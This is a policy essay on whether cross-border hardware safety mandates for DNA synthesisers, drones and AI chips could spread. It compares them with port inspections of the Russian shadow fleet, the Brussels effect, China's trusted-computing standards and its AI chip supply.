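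These figures do not show whether the Memorandum works. A higher detention rate could mean that ships are worse, officers are stricter or the database is better at picking out bad ships. Accident rates would be a better test. Asian and Pacific port authorities made 35,546 inspections in 2025 under a similar agreement, the Tokyo MOU. The Tokyo MOU's annual report, quoted in *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, credits inspections with helping to eliminate substandard ships and cites a falling accident rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate.

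That is the regime's assessment of its own work. A correlation also cannot separate the effect of inspections from the effects of newer ships and better navigation equipment. The Tokyo MOU also reports that the number of under-performing ships has risen for three years. In the Black Sea, where a third group of states inspects ships, the detention rate reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

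Inspection statistics also leave out ships that don't stop at the ports where inspections take place. Officers detained only 2.7% of the oil tankers they inspected in the Paris MoU region in 2025, which suggests that tankers there are in better condition than most ships. But that figure excludes the hundreds of older tankers that pass the same coasts without stopping.

### The fleet that carries sanctioned oil

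After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries and the EU banned their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a set price. Their insurers dominated the marine insurance market, so the rule also affected buyers in countries that had imposed no sanctions. Traders responded by putting together a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance.

The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), published by Ukraine's KSE Institute, counted 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in October 2026. They moved 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels that Russia exported by sea each day, and 93% of them were more than 15 years old. The whole fleet is larger, but estimates of its size vary. The British government counts more than 700 ships, while the maritime data company Windward counts over 2,100 worldwide, including those that carry oil for other countries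 under sanctions.

The sanctions still apply to some of Russia's oil shipping. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) found that tankers with owners or insurers in the sanctioning countries carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil that month. But Russia's income from seaborne crude that month was the highest in records going back to January 2022, mainly because of higher prices.

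Many shadow tankers have used false registrations. In The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), the IMO describes criminals who build convincing websites, pose as a country's registry and issue forged certificates. Almost 40 states have reported misuse of their flags, and some of the countries named on such certificates have no international registry. The IMO's database listed 587 ships under false flags in late November, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of the 529 had no recognised company checking their construction and condition.

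An inspector who checked such a certificate on the website printed on it would find everything in order, so inspectors of proof-checking devices would need a list of genuine root keys from a separate source. The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* reports that criminals can also give a tanker the identity of a scrapped ship. Device inspectors would have an advantage here, because criminals cannot copy a secret key that never leaves its chip.

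Other tankers use real registries but change them often. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Twenty of them came from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 have already left, mainly for Russia's. Sierra Leone's flag ranks second in the shadow fleet, with 19% of the oil, but it is only on the Grey List. The Paris Memorandum's members cannot lower a flag's rating for ships they never inspect.

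Insurance is another weakness. In October, 42% of the shadow tankers had Russian insurance, and 90% of those were under sanctions, which could complicate payment after an accident. In 2026 the Caroline Bezengi ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, and Oman had to deal with the oil from a ship that others had failed to regulate. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), a summary of an opinion article, puts the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud, and no insurer had come forward by September.

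### Boarding ships that do not call

Tankers from Russia's Baltic ports reach the ocean through the Danish straits and the English Channel, close to some of the world's strictest port inspectors. But a ship that passes without calling at a port falls outside the normal inspection system, as the Paris MoU acknowledges.

False flags also gave European governments a legal basis for boarding ships, because Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality. During 2026 Britain, France, Belgium and Sweden boarded and seized tankers, and EU naval missions began stopping them further from Europe. On 13 November EU forces boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean and confirmed that its flag was false. Ship-tracking sites listed the tanker under the flag of Zimbabwe, which has no coast, according to *EU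 Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker* (Cook, 2026).

On 1 December Spanish commandos boarded an empty tanker, the Soufia 1, off Oman. They photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it continue. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows checking a ship's nationality but does not automatically allow seizing it for breaking sanctions. Information from the boarding could still lead to new sanctions or action at the ship's next port. France and Britain called a meeting for 4 December to consider more boardings and more pressure on flag states.

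The boardings appear to have made false flags less attractive, but the shadow fleet kept carrying Russian oil. Wickenden counted 40 shadow vessels under false flags at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of the fleet's Russian oil carried under Russia's flag rose from 6% to 47%. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), found that 107 vessels joined Russia's registry between January 2025 and June 2026.

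A tanker under the Russian flag has a real nationality, so Article 110 no longer gives a navy grounds to board it. Russian warships have also begun to escort tankers, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). Port inspectors from the Paris Memorandum's members checked only four Russian-flagged ships in 2025, partly because the EU has barred such ships from its ports since 2022.

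Stricter checks on certificates could have a similar effect on devices. They would catch a workshop that sells synthesisers with forged approvals, but its customers might then buy from sellers in a state that openly permits unlocked machines. Participating states would know more about where the machines came from but would be no better able to stop people from using them.

### Which devices have to visit?

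Port inspection would work best for equipment that has to enter a participating state to be useful. A delivery company must import foreign drones before it can fly them there, and some governments already limit such imports. Officials could require every drone to contain an approved lock, whether or not its maker's government supports the mandate, and ground any that fail inspection. But just as shadow tankers avoid ports like Rotterdam, where they could be inspected, someone who smuggles in a drone for a single attack will not present it to officials.

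DNA synthesisers and AI accelerators can operate without leaving a non-participating state. Only their products need to cross the border, and these are harder to control. For example, the EU bans fuel made from Russian crude, but Wickenden found that twelve shipments from refineries that process Russian crude reached EU ports in October 2026.

Participating states could still demand inspections abroad as a condition of doing business. A foreign cloud company might let inspectors check its accelerators if it wanted customers in those states, just as owners of Liberian-flagged ships accept inspections so that they can use European ports. It would have less reason to agree if it could fill its data centres with other customers. The shadow fleet, for example, does not need European buyers. China and India took at least 45% of the oil it carried in October, and the destination of another 47% was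 unknown.

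## When a large market's device rules spread abroad

A large market can sometimes spread its product rules without a treaty or threats against other governments. Companies selling there have to meet the rules, and some then sell the same product everywhere because one design is cheaper than two. If this happened with proof-checking devices, buyers in a non-participating state would get the lock even if their government had never asked for it.

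Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU makes most of its rules. Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards without using international institutions or seeking other countries' cooperation. In *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (2021), a review of Bradford's later book on the subject, Patrin recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to tell manufacturers about new EU laws.

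### Bradford's five conditions

The effect does not follow from market size alone. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, gives five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- The government has the regulatory capacity to write detailed rules and enforce them.
- It also has the political will to make its rules strict. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the looser ones too.
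- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they live, while capital can go to a country with lighter regulation.
- Companies do not find it worthwhile to make separate versions for different markets.

Bradford considers the last condition the most useful for explaining why some rules spread and others do not. The obstacle to separate versions can be legal, as when two companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. It can also be technical, if a service is hard to divide by country, or economic, if two production lines would each be too small to be efficient. Some companies could divide their products but keep to one standard for the sake of their reputation.

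Devices covered by hardware mandates differ on the fourth condition. Customers who want to fly drones in Europe cannot avoid a European rule by going elsewhere, but AI companies can rent computing abroad and laboratories can order DNA from foreign suppliers.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) refine the first condition in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The absolute size of the market determines whether a company stays in it, while its size relative to the rest of the world affects whether the company sells the compliant version elsewhere. The industry also has to include multinational firms. If every manufacturer sells only in its own country, as most metal producers do, no foreign rule can spread through their products.

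### Spread by companies and imitation by governments

Bradford calls voluntary compliance with EU rules by companies outside the EU the de facto Brussels effect, and the adoption of EU-style laws by other governments the de jure effect. The two effects would protect a participating state in different ways.

A company that fits locks to all its drones can stop whenever the economics change. Its decision also does not bind a local competitor that never sells to participating states, and someone planning an attack would look for that competitor's drones. A law covers both manufacturers if the government enforces it.

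Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways EU rules become foreign law. A government may copy a rule because it expects the rule to work. The EU may promote its approach in international standards bodies, or attach conditions to trade. Companies that already comply may also lobby their own governments to impose the same costs on local rivals. Such lobbying would turn voluntary compliance abroad into binding law, but Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had demonstrated this for only one EU regulation, a scheme for auditing companies' environmental management. This kind of lobbying is more common with American and Californian rules.

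Copied laws can also achieve less than the number of copies suggests. More than a dozen countries imitated the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the original produced few significant lawsuits even in Europe. China's 2021 privacy law protects people against companies in much the same way as the EU's privacy regulation, but it doesn't protect them against the state.

Some governments may copy a rule only to keep access to the European market. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical account from a Washington think tank, cites a study that found this motive behind the spread of European privacy standards. ITIF objects that people in the copying countries had no democratic say in the rules. This is also a practical problem for a safety mandate, because a government that never wanted the rule has little reason to pay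 to enforce it.

### The choice between one design and two

Suppose a manufacturer has already built a certified version of its device for participating states and has to decide what to sell elsewhere. If customers everywhere are equally happy with the lock, one worldwide design is cheaper when

F > m × Q

Here F is the fixed cost of developing and maintaining a second version without the safety mechanism, m is the mechanism's cost per unit, and Q is the number of units the company expects to sell where the mandate does not apply.

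In a hypothetical case, a second version costs $50 million and the mechanism costs $5 per device. The two options cost the same if the company sells 10 million units outside the mandate. A company that expects to sell 4 million units there would include the mechanism in all of them, spending $20 million on a part that those customers' governments do not require, to avoid the $50 million cost of a second version. At 30 million units, the mechanisms would cost $150 million, so the company would make a second version and save $100 million.

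Sales inside the mandate help to determine whether a company complies or leaves the market, but once it has complied, only outside sales enter the formula. The rule is therefore more likely to spread when participating states buy most of the world's supply, or when the whole market is small. Benchtop synthesisers sell in small numbers, and the SecureDNA screening software runs on a $50 computer. Even if a manufacturer sold 10,000 machines outside the mandate, adding that computer to each would cost only $500,000, probably less than designing and supporting a second model.

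Splitting costs more than the engineering alone, because the company also has to document and test the second version separately and work out which customers may receive which version. Siegmann and Anderljung expect identifying customers to be cheap for software, since a good-faith check of a customer's internet address may be enough. Companies that already make regional versions lose less by making another.

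A more important complication is that foreign customers may dislike the lock. If d is the amount by which it reduces what each of them will pay, the condition becomes

F > (m + d) × Q

If customers outside the mandate would pay $45 less for a locked device, the company splits its product line once outside sales exceed 1 million, instead of 10 million. But buyers may see the European standard as a sign of quality. If they would pay $5 more, the higher price covers the cost of the mechanism, and the company has no reason to split the line at any sales volume.

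### Chargers and hazardous substances

The EU's common charger rule is an example of a hardware requirement that spread. All new phones and many other portable devices sold in the EU must support charging through a USB-C port, according to the European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024). The rule took effect for these devices on 28 December 2024 and for laptops on 28 April 2026. From 14 December 2028, chargers for such equipment will also need at least one USB-C port, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

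After a decade of using its own Lightning port on iPhones, Apple switched them to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline. This fits the formula, because a USB-C port costs about as much as the port it replaces and foreign customers lose little from the change. A separate iPhone for Europe would have cost Apple money for almost no benefit. Apple already used USB-C on many other products, so it might eventually have changed the iPhone without the rule.

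The European charger rule has gaps that a hardware mandate might share. The Local (2026) reports that it exempts some gaming and professional laptops that need more power, and that people can keep selling second-hand computers with other chargers if these were already on the European market. A second-hand exemption would matter more for synthesisers, because an old one without a lock is as dangerous as a new one, while an old charging port is only a minor nuisance.

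EU limits on hazardous substances in electronics, such as lead and mercury, spread partly through imitation. Siegmann and Anderljung list the directive containing these limits among the European laws that served as models for Chinese legislation. Companies would also have had trouble keeping two versions apart, since a factory that used leaded solder only for some countries would need separate stocks of parts and would risk mixing them up. Nor could it use software to vary the lead content of finished boards by country.

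### Changes that stayed in Europe

When the rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in the EU and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung call this late forking, because the versions separate near the end of production. Early forking, such as collecting different data and training a new AI model for Europe, costs much more and gives a company a stronger reason to sell one version everywhere.

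Physical changes can stay in one region too. From February 2027, EU law will require many products to have batteries that users can replace. Nintendo is redesigning its Switch 2 console to comply, making it 14 grams heavier and slightly reducing its battery capacity, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo confirms Switch 2 will get revision with replaceable batteries in Europe*. iFixit's *Kindle and Switch Replaceable Batteries Show EU Laws Are (Slowly) Working* says Nintendo will sell this version only in the EU. Tom's Hardware reports that the packaging will carry an extra code to mark it as a separate product for regulatory purposes. A console that sells by the million can easily cover the cost of a second design, even one that differs only slightly from the first.

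Apple took a third course with Siri AI, the new version of its assistant. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple announced in June that it would offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access on equal terms. Apple said regulators wanted it to let any virtual assistant read users' private data and control their apps. It had proposed introducing, over 18 months, an intermediary program to give rival assistants safer access.

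The European Commission disputed this account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the Act stopped Apple from introducing new products and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to the Associated Press report *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June. In October, *iPhone, iPad, Mac* (Godard, 2026) still listed Siri AI among ten Apple features missing in Europe, along with call recording and the ability to control an iPhone from a Mac.

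The EU's rule did not change the product Apple sells elsewhere. If a company responded to a safety mandate by withholding a feature from a participating state, the mandate would not have failed there, because nobody in that state could misuse the feature. But customers who see people abroad using it may press their government to relax the mandate.

### A check that the manufacturer can switch off

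A proof check is unusually easy to confine to one region. It needs secure hardware, but firmware (the permanent software that runs a device) determines whether the hardware blocks an unapproved action. A manufacturer could therefore put the same chips in every device and switch the check off for customers outside the mandate.

This gives the company a third choice. It still pays for the mechanism in every unit, but it no longer loses the customers who dislike the lock. The table uses the earlier numbers ($5 for the mechanism, a $45 loss per customer and $50 million for a separate chip) and assumes developing and supporting a regional setting costs $500,000.

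| Sales outside the mandate | Cost with the check on everywhere | Cost with the same chip but the check off abroad | Cost with a separate chip abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $250,000 | $525,000 | $50 million |
| 1 million | $50 million | $5.5 million | $50 million |
| 20 million | $1 billion | $100.5 million | $50 million |

The company leaves the check on everywhere only if it expects to sell fewer than about 11,000 units outside the mandate. Between that number and 9.9 million units, its cheapest choice is to ship the certified chip there with the check off. Nearly every device in the world could then contain a certified chip while the check operated only in participating states, so counting certified chips would greatly overstate the protection.

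Chip designers already make regional versions for fairly small markets, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800 for China. AI accelerators are so expensive that even a slight preference among foreign buyers for an unlocked version could justify making one.

A regional setting could also weaken the lock where the mandate applies. If the manufacturer signs one firmware file for Europe and another for countries without a mandate, a laboratory in Europe might install the foreign file. Checking the user's internet address would not stop this, since anyone can disguise one. The chip would need a permanent record of its permitted region, such as a microscopic fuse that the factory blows, and even then a smuggler could import a chip made for another region.

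Participating states could instead require their own manufacturers to leave the check on in every unit they export. This would be an export control rather than a Brussels effect, which relies on the company's costs, and it would not apply to factories abroad. Dormant hardware would still help if a non-participating state later joined, because that state could switch on the checks without replacing its machines, provided the chips could accept an update.

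### A 2022 forecast for AI rules

When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to extend some of its requirements to other countries, particularly for medical devices and for software that manages workers. They thought the rules on record-keeping, risk management and cybersecurity were likely to spread because much of the cost comes from setting up a system once. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot seemed less likely to spread, since a company can add that notice for European users alone. They also thought outright bans were unlikely to spread, because a ban removes a product from the European market without creating a compliant version to sell elsewhere.

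The European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with substantial changes, including new rules for general-purpose models, so these estimates do not apply directly to the law now in force.

One of Siegmann and Anderljung's secondary predictions has held up well. They expected most of the Digital Markets Act to have little effect on products outside Europe, because companies could follow different policies in different places and had much to gain from the practices the Act prohibited. Apple's decision on Siri AI fits this prediction, though Apple went further by withholding the feature in Europe instead of offering a compliant version there.

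However, the iPhone's new port and the continued copying of European privacy law show that the effect has not disappeared. News reports probably make it look weaker than it is, because a company attracts more attention by withholding a feature or announcing a European model than by quietly selling the compliant design everywhere.

Bradford argues that if the five conditions hold, two equal great powers will not end up with rival standards, because the stricter regulator will prevail. But Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies often already make products specifically for China, and China's own security standards and chip suppliers would make a foreign lock easier to refuse.

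### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on device security, will test the effect more directly. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. It covers products from baby monitors to computer programs, wherever the manufacturer is based. A synthesiser that contacts a regulator over the internet would probably fall within it.

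The Act came into force in December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The main ones apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers will then have to build security into the design of their products and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the products' lives. Some products that are particularly important for security may need an outside assessment before they go on sale, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains. Compliant products will carry the CE mark, the EU's general sign of conformity, and national authorities will enforce the rules.

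Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a full notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Manufacturers file these reports through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

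Some software developers consider the coming duties too heavy. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who complains that companies will have to provide free security updates for at least five years, and that this period restarts whenever someone buys a particular version of an app. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is meant to clarify how these support periods work, but it is not binding.

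Much of the Act could spread because a security fix costs a lot to write but almost nothing to send to more customers. Withholding a fix made for Europe would save a manufacturer little and leave customers elsewhere exposed. But most owners want the protection from attackers that the Act requires, while a proof-checking device also has to stop its owner from doing certain things. Even if manufacturers adopt the Act's security standards worldwide after December 2027, they might switch off a proof check wherever the law allows.

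## China's trusted-computing standards and its own chip supply

China is better placed than any other country to refuse a foreign hardware lock because it has its own secure-hardware standards and makes its own AI chips. It has already faced a similar choice over the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in billions of devices. The Chinese government first promoted a domestic rival, then supported an international version that could use Chinese cryptography.

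### What a Trusted Platform Module does

The module creates and stores cryptographic keys and never releases the private ones. It also records which software a computer loads when it starts, and reports this to others, as the industry body behind the specification explains in Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015). Before each program runs, the computer sends the TPM a hash of it, and the TPM updates a stored value:

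new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the program)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins its two inputs end to end. Software can add to this record but cannot rewrite it, so altering one program changes the final value. In a check called attestation, an employer can send a laptop a random number, which the TPM signs together with the final value. If the signature is valid and the value matches approved software, the employer knows what the laptop loaded.

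A TPM mostly reports what a computer is running, while a proof-checking device would also have to refuse some actions. Both depend on a key inside the chip, so both depend on the chip's manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of the key and forge attestations, or weaken the chip's random number generator to make its keys easier to guess. A buyer would struggle to detect either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. A government that fears American surveillance has reason to want security chips that its own engineers designed.

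### A domestic module with Chinese algorithms

In 2006 and 2007 China began requiring foreign companies to register every product with encryption they used there, according to an American embassy cable held by WikiLeaks (2008). In December 2007 it issued specifications for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), its equivalent of the TPM. Three months later, nine ministries and agencies ruled that the government could buy encryption products for national security uses only from an approved catalogue.

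The TCM does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. The Chinese interface standard, *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), defines it as a hardware module that performs cryptographic operations and has protected storage. The TPM specification of the time used the American hash function SHA-1 and RSA signatures, so one chip could not easily satisfy both standards.

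The TPM became an international standard in May 2009, but Chinese law tightly restricted its sale and use. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (International Cryptographic Module Conference, 2015) explains that companies could sell security hardware, including TPM chips, only if the state cryptography office had certified it. It was illegal to sell or use foreign encryption products in China, except for software.

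The Trusted Computing Group made a compromise possible by redesigning TPM 2.0 so that manufacturers could fit different cryptographic algorithms into a common structure. The group had also been working with Chinese companies and academics through a regional forum since 2009. China voted to approve TPM 2.0 as an international standard in 2015, as did Russia and the United States. Germany is not listed among the countries in favour. German comments on the draft had included a proposal to withdraw it, partly because of concerns about who would control the protected computer, so America's rivals were not alone in distrusting the design.

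Members of the Chinese forum later proposed a way to add SM2 encryption, and the Trusted Computing Group included it in a 2020 draft. In 2023 foreign suppliers objected to a draft Chinese standard that would have required them to replace TPMs with China's own TCMs in more advanced office equipment. The final version, published in 2024, made the TCM optional, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

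A hardware mandate could copy this approach by specifying what a device must check and letting each country choose the cryptography. But a TPM mainly protects its owner, while other countries also have to trust a signature on a DNA order or an AI training run. If a government secretly knew how to break its own algorithm, it could forge approvals that every other country's equipment would accept. Participating states might therefore require two signatures on each approval, one from each country's system.

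### WAPI

China was less successful when it tried to make its cryptography compulsory. In 2003 it required Wi-Fi equipment to use a domestic security standard called WAPI. WAPI's cipher, secret at the time, is now called SM4. China dropped the mandate after the US government complained that it would restrict foreign companies' access to the Chinese market, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2006).

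China then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt WAPI, but in March 2006 ISO's members rejected it in favour of the American-backed 802.11i (TV Technology's *Chinese encryption technology rejected*). Some members complained about intense lobbying during the five-month ballot, according to InformationWeek. The Chinese group behind WAPI said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the engineering body responsible for 802.11i had misled voters, and it blamed Intel's dominance of the process (InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*).

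Chinese companies would have benefited from international approval of WAPI, because they had a head start with the standard and could have licensed it abroad. After WAPI failed to win approval, China continued to promote it at home. Trade pressure had stopped China from imposing WAPI on foreign manufacturers, but China remained unconvinced that the foreign alternative was trustworthy.

### The summons of Nvidia

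On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature (China Daily, 2025). It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, but its statement did not identify a specific flaw in the H20.

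Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had told the Associated Press its chips had no backdoors for remote control. A few days later, the company argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that nobody should add such controls. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

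The Chinese regulator's suspicion looked more plausible because it could quote proposals by American politicians, although the location-check bill in Congress does not require a remote shutdown. Chinese commentators suggested extending the inquiry to other American chips, according to Asia Times.

### Import rules in 2026

In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters had to identify the chips' eventual users, including remote ones, and send the chips through an American testing laboratory so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. That detour would probably not reassure a Chinese official worried about tampering.

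Beijing approved purchases selectively. It reportedly made some approvals conditional on buying a minimum amount of Chinese hardware, under a "70:30" ratio, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the government wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running models. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity without giving up on self-sufficiency.

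The first H200 deliveries arrived in August. American licences allowed each customer up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while the stockpile in Hong Kong still needed permission. Chinese companies wanted far more of these chips than their government was letting in, and a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

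On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia did this despite having American approval for the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). China's AI companies will therefore depend even more on domestic chips, smuggling and whatever computing they can still rent abroad.

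### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei is the largest Chinese producer, and its Ascend chips accounted for more than three-quarters of the domestic computing capacity that ChinaTalk counted in April 2026. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, came second with about 8%.

Estimates of Huawei's early output differ widely. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascends in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put total shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. Many of those chips contained processors that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by getting round export controls, so the figures overstate what China could make by itself.

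For 2026, Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million chips. It arrived at this figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly, and Huawei has had to find several substitutes or outside sources:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
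| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis's much lower forecast for 2026 covers only chips with HBM from CXMT, China's main memory maker. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, The Decoder reported. Epoch's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is similar, at 240,000. The rest of Epoch's total comes from slower memory and from a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year.

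Even 240,000 could be too high. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reports that CXMT delayed its more advanced HBM3 memory to the second half of 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

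Analysts also disagree about whether memory is the only serious limit. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, while SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have advanced capacity for about 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic because SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC and takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar TSMC products. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced manufacturing, memory and packaging as severe constraints. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026 but faces the same problems, according to Tom's Hardware.

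Huawei is further behind Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These figures don't account for Huawei's weaker software, which probably makes the real gap wider. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

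A safety mandate also has to consider absolute quantities, because computing power that is enough to train a dangerous model is no safer when another country has more. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents are enough for eight data centres of 100,000 each. Under optimistic assumptions about memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be well behind Nvidia, but at least half of what Nvidia is producing this year.

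### Market share and exports

Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company acknowledged that market data were hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Li reported in July 2026 that Chinese suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Some analysts expect them to reach 90% (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

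Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia's share in China had already "dropped to zero". That is hard to reconcile with an October report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Estimates of market share also depend on whether analysts count chips, revenue or computing power, and on whether they include smuggled goods. Li's figures suggest that Chinese chips have gained most in running models, while Nvidia still dominates training for the most advanced ones.

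China probably exports few AI accelerators because its own companies are short of them. Blablová and Rahman explain that American rules also make it legally risky to use advanced Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world. But once Chinese manufacturers have chips to spare, they could become the obvious suppliers for countries that reject a hardware mandate.

### Hardware that rivals could both trust

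Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for blocs that distrust each other to share secure hardware, including a joint, open design. Engineers could start from existing open-source security projects, or design a new system together and justify every choice to one another. A backdoor is harder to hide if its author has to explain why each part is better than the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie think a new design may be most necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because experts can formally verify software and chip logic much more easily than physical defences.

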